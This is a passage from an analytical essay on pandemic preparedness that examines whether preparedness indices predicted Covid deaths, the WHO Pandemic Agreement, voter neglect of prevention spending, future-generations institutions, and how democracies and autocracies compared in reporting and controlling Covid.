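Covid tested the index within months, and the index seemed to fail badly. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) lists six studies from 2020 in which countries with higher scores did worse. One of these, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020), found that deaths per million tended to rise with scores. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The share of the population aged 65 or over was a better guide to deaths, which were about 10% higher for each extra percentage point.

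These studies came too early. Goldschmidt followed 20 European countries and found a correlation of +0.52 in July 2020, none at the end of that year, −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 at the end of 2021. The virus had reached rich, well-connected western Europe first. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in the group in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later.

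The early studies also relied on official counts of Covid deaths, which penalised countries that counted properly. Researchers can avoid this by using excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would lead them to expect. They still have to allow for age. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, did so by dividing each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if Covid had killed people of each age at the American rate. Suppose that rate was 0.1% for people under 65 and 1.4% for older people. Two countries of ten million people, with the same number of excess deaths, then get very different results:

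| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Share aged 65 or over | 20% | 5% |
| Expected deaths under 65 | 8 million × 0.1% = 8,000 | 9.5 million × 0.1% = 9,500 |
| Expected deaths at 65 or over | 2 million × 1.4% = 28,000 | 0.5 million × 1.4% = 7,000 |
| Total expected deaths | 36,000 | 16,500 |
| Excess deaths | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Ratio | 0.56 | 1.21 |

The younger country did more than twice as badly, although the two countries' unadjusted death rates were equal. Across 183 countries, adjusting for age changed the correlation between scores and excess deaths from +0.11, which could easily be chance, to −0.39. The correlation remained after Ledesma and colleagues accounted for national income.

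*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the same reversal in stages. After 300 days, each 10% increase in the index was associated with about 3% more reported deaths. After correcting for undercounting, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after also adjusting for age, with 10% fewer, though even this last result was barely statistically significant.

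There are two reasons to be careful with the result from 183 countries. First, many poor countries don't register every death, so their excess mortality has to be estimated with models, and Ledesma and colleagues did not get the same result when they used estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*. Second, some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organisations behind the index, as the GHS Index website acknowledges.

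The detailed results support preparation less strongly than the headline result does. The strongest correlation was with effective government, at −0.60. The correlations with rehearsing response plans (−0.12) and with the ability to run an emergency operation (−0.03) were not distinguishable from chance. Perhaps competent governments do better at everything, including disease control. Or the index may measure competence reasonably well but be poor at distinguishing a serious exercise from one whose findings nobody acts on. Britain's experience suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

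### Preparedness or wealth?

Rich countries tend to have higher scores and better hospitals, so in a comparison of all countries the effect of wealth can look like the effect of preparation. Among Goldschmidt's 20 European countries, income per person predicted excess mortality slightly better than the index did, with a correlation of −0.71 against −0.69.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) is a closer test. It takes 59 countries with complete monthly death records, projects each country's 2015–2019 trend forward, and measures how far actual deaths exceeded that projection in each year to 2024. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link almost disappeared afterwards. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the link was weaker, and in most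 years it was not statistically significant.

In a comparison of the six categories for 2021 alone, only early detection and the risk environment were significantly linked to mortality. The model predicted excess mortality of 11.6% for a typical advanced economy and 28.3% for a typical emerging one, with the risk environment contributing most to the gap. Stronger health systems made surprisingly little difference.

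Jang and colleagues conclude that scores mainly reflect a country's wealth and institutions. They are probably right, but this doesn't show that preparation is useless. The study splits 59 countries into two groups. Each group is small and its countries have similar scores, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. The six categories also overlap, so their effects are hard to separate. The scores come from the 2021 edition of the index, when governments had already been responding to Covid for more than a year. The finding on early detection fits what happened in South Korea and Taiwan, but it is based on a single year.

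*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) argues that such indices exist to reveal gaps a country can fill, such as too few laboratories, and shouldn't be judged by how well they predict outcomes. Laboratories are necessary for a good response but don't guarantee one, because leaders may fail to use them and the public may not trust the leaders. Governments can hold one another to a promise to build laboratories, but not to a promise to have good leaders. A single death toll also leaves out changes over time and the social harm caused by the response.

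This is a good reason to keep the indices as checklists. Checklists still rely partly on prediction, because a gap is worth filling only if filling it would improve the result, and governments still shouldn't treat a high score as reassurance. A more useful test would measure performance directly, for example by giving laboratories an unfamiliar pathogen and timing how long they take to reach 10,000 people tested a day.

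### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, after three years of negotiation, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). The agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them, and it then needs 60 ratifications.

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating companies would give WHO rapid access to 20% of the relevant products as they made them during a pandemic, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. This exchange addresses a problem that arose in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO's laboratories because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it couldn't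 afford.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September talks raised the question of contracts with manufacturers, which developing countries want to be binding. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the campaign group Third World Network, reports that countries had not even settled which pathogens the annex would cover. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) gives the new target as May 2027.

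Developing countries made a similar demand before they joined the ozone treaty, but rich governments could meet it by paying into a fund. Under the Pandemic Agreement, rich governments would have to allow vaccine exports while their own voters were waiting for doses. The agreement also lacks trade limits like those that made it expensive to stay out of the ozone treaty.

### What governments have kept and cut

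The United States has rejected the agreement. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, said "we're not going to participate in that" (UN Geneva, *nations adopt historic pledge guard against future pandemics*, 2025). The country, which had been WHO's largest funder according to Pharmaceutical Technology, also left the organisation in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. In September 2026, American objections helped block consensus on a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness. *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that most countries still supported the text, though Italy thought WHO's recent agreements threatened national sovereignty and the European Union worried about patents.

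Domestic cuts in the United States affect how quickly the country can make vaccines. In 2025 the health department cancelled a contract for an H5N1 vaccine and then ended 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can design within days of learning a virus's genetic sequence. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that other types would be better. Even if he is right about protection, the other types generally take longer to produce, and speed matters most in a reserve against an unknown virus.

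Other preparations have survived or grown. South Korea made its disease control centre a more independent agency in September 2020. Amendments strengthening the International Health Regulations came into force on 19 September 2025 (WHO, 2025), though the United States had rejected them. The amendments add a level of alert above the existing ones, the "pandemic emergency".

In Britain, Hallett recommended regular national exercises, with each government publishing its findings within three months and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. These deadlines would have made it much harder for governments to fail to act on the lessons of Alice and Cygnus. In autumn 2025 the British government held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic rehearsal so far, based on an invented enterovirus, a type of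 virus that often infects children. Unlike Cygnus, it started when the disease first appeared, so officials had to decide whether to try to contain it.

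## Keeping preparation funded when nothing happens

Governments have to fund a pandemic stockpile of masks through many budgets before anyone needs it. Even if the chance of a severe pandemic is 3% a year, the chance of one during a four-year term is only about 11%. A government that gets rid of the stockpile will therefore probably finish its term before anyone needs the masks, and it can spend the savings at once on something voters will notice. A government that keeps the stockpile gets little credit even if a pandemic comes, because voters see the deaths that occurred but can't identify the people the masks saved.

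Many political scientists have concluded that voters don't value prevention. If that is true, a democracy can keep funding preparation only by protecting the budget from electoral pressure. If voters do value prevention but never hear about it, publicizing the work would help more.

### How voters responded to disaster spending

The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra, who compared federal spending with votes in about 3,100 US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided federal programmes into relief, such as compensation for ruined crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, and added up what each county received in the three years before each election. Between 1985 and 2004, relief averaged $3.05 billion a year, while preparedness averaged only $195 million.

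Counties differ in many ways that affect both disasters and votes, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and removed the national swing at each election. They also controlled for storm and flood damage, and for the county's previous vote because presidents sent more relief to places that already supported them.

Where disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the data rule out an effect as large as that of relief. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not money for shared needs such as clearing debris.

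These voters were not short-sighted in the usual sense. Counting spending from only the last year before the election gave much the same result as counting all three years, so they had not just forgotten the earlier spending. They also failed to reward unusually large preparedness projects and those that began and ended within one presidential term.

To estimate what preparedness was worth, Healy and Malhotra looked at the damage that followed it. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles went with 0.105% less damage in the next one. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so

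damage avoided = 0.105% × $47 billion ≈ $49.4 million

extra spending = 1% × $670 million = $6.7 million

damage avoided per dollar ≈ $7.37

Flood walls last longer than one election cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimated the total benefit of such works at about $15 per dollar spent, assuming that they lose 6% of their value a year and that the money could have earned 4% elsewhere. Statistical error alone puts the range at about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average, and the next project is probably less valuable than those the government chose first. A 2017 study by the National Institute of Building Sciences, cited in the Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Community and Coast*, found a return of $6 per dollar on federal mitigation grants. Even a return of $3 per dollar would justify spending more.

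Government spending on preparedness instead fell from 28 cents for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 1 cent before the 2004 election, excluding grants to fire departments.

### Impatience or doubt

In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Jacobs and Matthews used an experiment to study why voters behave like this, which election results can't show. They described a reform that would cost people something now and prevent a crisis in a public programme later. Some participants read that the crisis was five years away, and others that it was 40. On Good Authority, a political science website, they report that support was nearly 20 percent higher in the five-year group.

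The main reason was that people were unsure a policy would still work as intended so far ahead, or that later politicians would keep the promise. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that people just preferred benefits sooner. This matters because a government can't make people patient, but it can ease their doubts about later politicians by making the promise harder to break.

Later experiments have complicated this result. Finns who chose between policies with rewards several elections away only slightly preferred the quicker ones, and those who distrusted politicians were no more impatient than the rest. This counts against the theory that distrust of politicians drives the preference for quick rewards. Other experiments have found that trust in the organisation delivering a policy matters more than how long the policy takes. Part of the problem is that the standard questions mix up dislike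 of waiting with dislike of risk, as *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* points out.

Preparing for a disaster also differs from reforming a pension because the benefit could come next year, if there is a flood or pandemic, or never. Doubt about whether the benefit will come should therefore matter even more than it did in the experiment by Jacobs and Matthews, and governments can't remove that doubt by promising to deliver on a particular date.

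### When voters know about prevention

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) most directly challenges the view that voters don't value prevention. It reports surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. When asked which the government should put first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Before the survey mentioned either idea, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words, about as many as brought up relief.

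Gilens and colleagues also asked people to judge imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused. Spending on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did.

This result and the 2009 one can both be right. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent, whereas real voters see relief on television and rarely hear about a strengthened dam. Similarly, Magontier found that local governments in the United States carried out more protective projects after severe storms only where newspapers had covered the storms heavily. Politicians may also misread the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, state legislators typically think their constituents care more about relief.

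There is less evidence from real votes. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990, and voters approved nine of them (82%). The approval rate for legislative referendums on all subjects was 75%, which would have given about eight. Supporters also tend to hold these votes soon after a disaster. California's $4.1 billion flood-control measure passed in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, though experts had called its levees a "ticking time bomb" months before the storm.

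In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials should feel "emboldened" to invest in disaster prevention. Research on actual elections supports only a more cautious version of this advice.

| Place | Policy | Effect on votes |
|---|---|---|
| French towns, 2008–2020 | Plans to reduce damage from natural hazards | No reward for mayors, though the plans protected town budgets |
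| Mexico City | Help for poorer households to cope with water shortages | More votes for the governing party in neighbourhoods that received it |
| California | Temporary ban on insurers dropping homeowners in wildfire areas | No overall reward; a modest one where few people had already lost insurance |

The French result comes from Morvan and Paty's *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024), and the Mexican one from Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez's *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (2025). *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* attributes the Californian pattern to whether voters thought the policy was enough to solve the problem. The policy that clearly won votes improved people's water supply at home, so they could see it working without waiting for a catastrophe.

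Public interest also fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. A programme that starts after a disaster may therefore have about two years of strong public support.

### Offices created to represent the future

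Several countries have tried to make up for weak public pressure by giving somebody the job of thinking ahead.

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early notice of the effects of new technologies. OTA answered to a board of members of Congress from both parties and could only advise. In 1983 it reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little scientific support for using them to screen employees. In 1988 the review helped persuade Congress to ban most private employers from using them this way.

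Critics said OTA's reports took too long, some were biased, and other bodies did the same work. After Republicans won Congress in 1994 and promised to shrink the government, a Senate party committee argued that "a lot of [its] duties" could go to the Congressional Research Service, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Congress cut off OTA's funding, and the office closed in September 1995.

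OTA's substitutes did much less. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 OTA publications in 23 years, including short papers, but only 16 technology assessments by GAO, the audit office, from 2002 to 2019. GAO then opened a larger science office, which still has no law of its own to protect it. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would provide that law and $13.4 million a year for ten years. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats backed a request for $6 million to restart OTA, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

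Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are all MPs. Once each term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee writes the reply. The committee seldom handles bills, and it is hard to name a law it changed. Its main achievement is that every government now has to put its long-term view in writing.

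Israel gave its commissioner more power. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, took office in 2001 and could demand information from ministries and comment on bills in most areas of domestic policy. Parliament had to give him time to prepare his opinion, so in effect he could delay a bill, though he couldn't block it. Members complained about the cost and about an unelected official interfering in their work. When his term ended in 2006, they didn't replace him, and in 2010 they abolished the post.

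Hungary's commissioner, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008 and could investigate complaints and go to court. He opposed a straw-burning power station planned for the Tokaj wine region. The plant was never built, though local winegrowers had fought it too. A new constitution in 2012 reduced the post to a deputy under the general ombudsman, with fewer staff and little independent power. Viktor Orbán's government was weakening many other checks on its power at the time, so the demotion may have had little to do with Fülöp's record.

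A 2015 law in Wales requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The Future Generations Commissioner, an office that still exists, can review their work and make recommendations that they must answer publicly, but cannot block their decisions. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it against the advice of a planning inspector. He cited the cost as well as the environmental damage, so Howe's influence is uncertain.

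Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, has no legal powers either, but it works inside the prime minister's department and trains officials from other ministries. Its position is secure because the same party has governed since 1959, and ministers can expect to still be in office when a distant benefit arrives. Yet in 2020 the government was slow to protect migrant workers in crowded dormitories, where more than 50,000 of them caught Covid. The centre's access to leaders evidently didn't ensure that anyone paid attention to people with little political influence.

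The Israeli and Hungarian posts had the strongest powers and lost them within a decade, which suggests that governments are more likely to abolish bodies that can obstruct them. But a lack of power doesn't protect a body either, since Congress closed OTA, which could only advise. Finland's committee may have lasted because its members are the politicians who would have to abolish it, and because it is little burden to them.

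### Ways to protect a programme

Governments can also protect preparation directly, without relying on a separate office to argue for it. Each common method has a typical weakness.

| Protection | How it fails | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Duty set by law | The law provides no money, or leaves the decision to an official | The word "may", or a deadline with no budget |
| Fund for several years | Politicians spend it on something else or let it run out | Transfers to other programmes |
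| Scheduled public reports | Reports come late, or nobody has to act on them | A missed date, or a reply with no deadlines |
| Named official | The post stays empty or disappears into a larger office | An acting head and a shrinking staff |
| Everyday use | The everyday purpose takes over | A growing budget with less for the emergency |

A legal duty can go unmet if it isn't funded, as the asteroid search shows. OTA closed for lack of funding even though Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it. A duty is much stronger when outsiders can sue to enforce it, as American environmental lawyers did when the government stopped acting on ozone.

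Funding for preparation is weakest when the law leaves the choice to one person. American presidents may add money for reducing future damage when they approve disaster relief, and for decades they nearly always did. In 2025 President Trump agreed to help 16 Virginia counties rebuild but refused the governor's request for this extra money. Scientific American's *Trump Quietly Halts Money to States for Preventing Disaster Damage* found no similar refusal in 27 years of records. The Invading Sea (2025) reports that governors requested this money 42 times from March to September 2025, and that the government had approved none of the requests by mid-September.

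A fund that lasts several years spares a programme from having to seek money every year, but the date it expires is as important as its size. In 2004 Congress gave Project BioShield $5.6 billion to spend over ten years on drugs and vaccines against biological attacks. Companies needed that assurance because the government was the only likely buyer. But Congress later moved some of the money to other programmes, and when the ten years ended it provided $255 million for the next year, less than half the earlier annual average.

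Public reports work by embarrassing whoever has neglected the problem, so they have to be published to have any effect. A 1990 law requires the US government to assess the effects of climate change every four years. President George W. Bush's administration missed the 2004 deadline and restarted the work only after a lawsuit and a 2007 court order. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 people who were writing the next assessment. Published recommendations can also be ignored. Britain's pandemic exercises produced sound recommendations that nobody had to answer, a weakness that the Welsh rule addresses by requiring public bodies to reply to the commissioner.

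A named official gives the public someone to hold responsible, but only while the post is filled. The White House opened a pandemic office in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and merged it into another office in 2018. Congress created a new one by law in 2022 so that a president could not simply close it, but the Trump administration left it almost without staff in 2025, which had much the same effect as closing it.

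Everyday use is probably the most reliable protection, because it gives a programme users who will complain if it stops. Taiwan's health insurance records helped doctors to identify travellers from Wuhan in 2020, but Taiwan would have paid for the records anyway. The everyday purpose can take over, however. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, Congress greatly increased grants to fire departments, which were useful every day. By Healy and Malhotra's count, federal preparedness spending over the three years before each election rose from $1.75 a person in 2000 to $3.55 in 2004. Without the firefighting grants, it fell from $1.59 to $0.53, so the rise in the total concealed a cut in preparation for floods and hurricanes.

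Some preparations, such as a spacecraft for deflecting asteroids, have no use until the threat appears. Their supporters have to rely on laws, funds and reports, or find another purpose for the money, as NASA did when it wanted a destination for its astronauts.

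## Checking whether democracies do worse than autocracies

Laws, multi-year funds and independent offices protect preparation from politicians who want results before the next election. An autocrat faces no such election, and one who expects to rule for decades can expect to be in power when a distant benefit arrives. Autocrats can also override an industry that objects to the early costs. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) adds that they have more options in an emergency because they need fewer people's consent and can ignore civil liberties.

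The argument for democracy is mainly about information. Journalists, opposition parties and independent scientists can publish news that officials would rather not hear, and courts can force a government to respond, as an American lawsuit did over ozone. Voters can remove leaders who refuse to admit a mistake. A democracy may therefore start later but choose better and change course sooner, which matters most when nobody knows at first what will work.

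Autocrats don't necessarily plan far ahead either, since a coup or an uprising can end their rule at any time. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a ruler who expects to lose power soon has reason to take whatever is available now, as a passing bandit would. Rees's "enlightened despot" would therefore also need to be secure in power to plan for the long term.

China's one-child policy fits both theories. In the late 1970s a group led by Song Jian, a missile scientist, projected that the population could pass four billion within a century, and in 1980 the leadership imposed a limit on births that few elected governments could have kept up. The leadership acted early, but the forecast was based on women continuing to have three children each, although the birth rate had halved during the 1970s. The policy lasted until 2015, years after Chinese demographers had warned that births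 were too low. India pressed millions of men into sterilisation for similar reasons in 1976, while Indira Gandhi ruled under emergency powers. When she allowed an election the next year, voters removed her government and the campaign collapsed.

### Three readings of low reported deaths

Covid-19 let researchers compare how nearly every country responded to the same threat. On official figures, autocracies did much better. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* (Annaka, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.38 between democracy scores and reported deaths per million in December 2020. Most studies in the 2023 review *COVID-19 and democracy* also link democracy with more reported infections.

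Cassan and Van Steenvoort (2021), in *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate*, distinguish three explanations for autocracies' lower reported death rates. Autocracies may have controlled the disease better, hidden deaths, or had different populations (for example, fewer old people), and all three can be true at once.

There is some evidence that autocracies controlled COVID-19 better. According to research that Knutsen and Kolvani cite, democracies waited until more people had died before imposing restrictions. But Knutsen and Kolvani's own comparison of official death counts with *The Economist*'s estimates of excess mortality, up to September 2021, shows how misleading the official counts are.

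| Average deaths per 100,000 people | Reported | Unreported (estimate) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 more democratic countries | 116 | 51 | 167 |
| 81 more autocratic countries | 39 | 152 | 191 |

Democracies reported three times as many deaths, yet their estimated total was slightly lower.

Governments sometimes undercount deaths without intending to. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimate that official figures included about 75% of Covid deaths in high-income countries but only 9% in sub-Saharan Africa, where health services often lacked the means to test patients. In *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, Neumayer and Plümper (2022) tried to separate dishonesty from limited capacity to count deaths by adjusting for income, age, vaccination, the strictness of restrictions and the quality of administration. They found that the most autocratic countries still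 left 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people unreported each month than the most democratic ones, equivalent to 6,350 deaths a month in a country of 50 million. They argue that autocrats and elected politicians both want to look successful, but autocrats are less likely to be caught because they have more control over health statistics and the press.

This estimate may be too high. Neumayer and Plümper also adjusted for recorded infections, which autocracies may undercount too, so a country with a large hidden outbreak would seem to have more deaths than its infections could explain. But the difference also appears in the unadjusted figures, and some cases are hard to explain without deliberate undercounting. Belarus never reported more than 11 Covid deaths in a day before 18 August 2021, but hacked passport records suggest that its excess mortality in the pandemic's first year was about 14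 times the official Covid toll.

Official counts of Covid deaths were far below excess mortality in both Russia and Peru, which is a democracy. Peru widened its definition of a Covid death, and its toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764. Russia's statistics agency attributed more than 81% of the country's extra deaths to Covid, but the government left its official count unchanged.

### The study of 80 countries

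Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* that democracy saved lives. They studied 80 countries in 2020, before vaccines were widely available, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's 0-to-10 Democracy Index. They adjusted for income per person, public health spending, globalisation, temperature, and the shares of people who were over 65 or overweight. Each extra point on the index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people. They also repeated the calculation for each of the index's five parts.

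| Part of the index | Difference in excess deaths per million for one extra point |
|---|---|
| Political culture | −327 |
| Functioning of government | −203 |
| Civil liberties | −149 |
| Political participation | −91 (could easily be chance) |
| Elections and pluralism | −76 |

If democracy caused the whole difference, moving a country from 4, the top of the authoritarian range, to 8 would prevent

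4 × 222 = 888 deaths per million

The average country in the study had 923. Democracy alone seems unlikely to prevent nearly that many. The index's five parts suggest what else it measures. Competitive elections most clearly separate democracies from autocracies, but they have the weakest of the four reliable links. The score for the functioning of government partly reflects competence and low corruption, which an autocracy can also have. Political culture includes people's confidence in their institutions.

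Trust may itself have affected infection rates. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which covers 177 countries up to September 2021, found that trust in other people explained 16.5% of the variation in infection rates and trust in government 7.4%, compared with 4.2% for national income. About 61% of the variation remained unexplained.

The 80-country study also covers only one year, so it can't show what happens when a country becomes more democratic. Only ten of the countries were authoritarian, partly because many autocracies don't keep or don't publish complete death records.

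Models can fill the gaps, but their predictors can distort the comparison. *The Economist*'s model uses measures of democracy among its 121 predictors, so comparing its estimates with democracy scores partly tests the model's own assumptions. WHO's model uses official Covid deaths as a predictor, so it probably underestimates the toll where governments hid deaths.

### Longer studies and administrative capacity

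Studies that follow the pandemic for longer reach different conclusions. *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality* found fewer excess deaths in more democratic countries, using data from 78 countries up to September 2021 and adjusting for age, gender, wealth and health coverage. *Does Democracy Save Lives?* (2025) also linked liberal democracy with lower excess mortality, and found that high mortality in one country raised mortality in neighbouring ones. But *The politics of COVID-19* (Landman and Smallman-Raynor, 2023) found no discernible difference between democracies and autocracies across 155 countries in 2020 and 2021. Region, age, income and air connections together explained 29% of the variation in excess mortality, and adding democracy scores did not significantly improve on that.

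Knutsen and Kolvani offer a way to reconcile these results. They measured administrative capacity with experts' ratings of how far a country's officials obey the law and treat people impartially. The best administrations were associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than the worst. Democracy had no clear effect on its own, and neither did income once they adjusted for administration, age and life expectancy.

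The effect of democracy depended on the quality of the administration. Where administration was very poor, democracy may have been associated with slightly more deaths. Among countries with administrations at least about as good as Mexico's or Poland's, the more democratic ones had fewer deaths. This makes sense, because ministers who fear voters still need officials who can trace contacts, and those officials' work is wasted if ministers don't want to know what they find. The result depends on *The Economist*'s model, but a different measure of administrative capacity gave a similar pattern.

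Most of these studies stop in 2021, a year before China stopped trying to eliminate every outbreak. By June 2022 it had reported about one Covid death per 100,000 people. After protests that November it lifted most restrictions within weeks, in winter, when many people over 80 had not had all their vaccine doses. Outside estimates put the deaths that followed at roughly one to two million, or 70 to 140 per 100,000. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* gives more than 250 excess deaths per 100,000 for both Britain and the United States by December 2022, so China still did better than either. But the same source gives 66 for Australia, a democracy that had also closed its borders and vaccinated most adults before reopening.

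### How warnings travelled in China

Leaders can act early only if a warning reaches them. The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, in Guangdong province, on 16 November 2002. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* records that the province did not inform the central government until 8 February 2003. The province told the public two days later, when it already had 218 cases. China then obstructed the entry of WHO investigators and understated the outbreak in Beijing. In April a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, disclosed much higher figures, which the foreign press published. The government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and the city's official count rose from 37 cases to 339.

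SARS led China to fix the technical part of the problem. *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014* says that disease reports once took 30 to 40 days to reach the health ministry by post, and until the end of 2003 they still had to pass through every level of government. In January 2004, a national computer system began collecting individual cases as hospitals entered them. According to *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases*, China spent 700 million yuan on this network, which connected 98% of medical institutions above county level directly to the national disease control centre.

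The network still failed to raise the alarm promptly in December 2019. Doctors in Wuhan had noticed an unusual pneumonia, but local health officials told hospitals to report to them first, outside the national system. On 30 December some of the doctors shared a laboratory result with colleagues online, and it soon leaked. The city announced 27 cases the next day. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* puts this announcement about 23 days after the outbreak began, compared with 87 days for SARS.

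The announcement left out the most important fact, which was that the disease spread between people. For much of January, Wuhan's health commission said it had no evidence of such spread and knew of no infected health workers. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, who later died of Covid, and other doctors who had warned people. The national government confirmed on 20 January that the disease spread between people. About five million people had left Wuhan by the time the authorities closed the city three days later. Doctors could use the new network to get a report to Beijing within hours, but it did not protect them from local officials who did not want the report sent.

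The leaked messages were more useful abroad, where they prompted Taiwan to start checking passengers from Wuhan early. Other democracies had better information but did much less. Britain and the United States had clear public warnings throughout February 2020, including pictures of overwhelmed hospitals in Wuhan, but did little for most of the month.

### Singapore and Vietnam

These comparisons depend heavily on how countries are classified. V-Dem counts Singapore as an autocracy, but the Economist Intelligence Unit called it a flawed democracy in 2020. Landman and Smallman-Raynor give it about 25 reported Covid deaths per 100,000 people by June 2022, close to Taiwan's 23 and New Zealand's 27. After SARS killed 33 people there in 2003, the government organised private clinics to treat patients in an outbreak and built a 330-bed centre for infectious diseases, which opened in 2019. Singapore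 is also very rich and has a capable, largely honest civil service. The big outbreak in its workers' dormitories looks like the neglect one would expect of a government that doesn't fear the voters, although those workers were foreigners who could not have voted in most democracies either.

Vietnam, where the Communist Party allows no opposition, reported 35 Covid deaths in 2020 in a population of about 97 million. A large hidden epidemic is unlikely, because it would have filled the hospitals. Wealth cannot explain this early success, since Vietnam's income per person in 2019 was about a twentieth of Singapore's. The government closed schools and the border with China early, traced the contacts of patients' contacts and quarantined people in army camps.

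Experience again seems to have helped. *Public Health in Asia during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, edited by van der Veere, Schneider and Lo, attributes Vietnam's readiness for COVID-19 to the SARS outbreak. In 2003 Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, recognised that a patient had something new and dangerous. Vietnam accepted foreign help within days and became the first country to stop the disease. It invited WHO's investigators in, whereas China, also a one-party communist state, obstructed them.

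Vietnam's success did not last. Like democratic Taiwan, it was slow to obtain vaccines, and the Delta variant spread widely there in 2021. By the end of that year, Vietnam had reported about 32,000 deaths, or 330 per million people.

### The five programmes by regime type

The table uses each country's type of government at the time.

| Programme | Who led | Who followed | Who cheated or concealed |
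|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | US, UK (democracies) | Other Western European countries, Japan (democracies) | Soviet Union (autocracy); a San Francisco laboratory (democracy) |
| Ozone | US, Canada, Sweden, Norway (democracies) | Rest of Western Europe, Japan, India (democracies); Soviet Union, China (autocracies) | Factories in China (autocracy); smugglers into the US (democracy) |
| Year 2000 | US, UK, Canada (democracies) | Italy, Japan (democracies); China (autocracy) | No known case |
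| Asteroids | US (democracy) | European countries, Japan (democracies); China (autocracy) | No known case |
| Pandemics | US, UK in planning; Taiwan, South Korea in containment (democracies) | Singapore, Vietnam (autocracies) | China over SARS; Belarus over Covid deaths (autocracies) |

Russia also missed its ozone deadline, but it did so openly and under an elected government.

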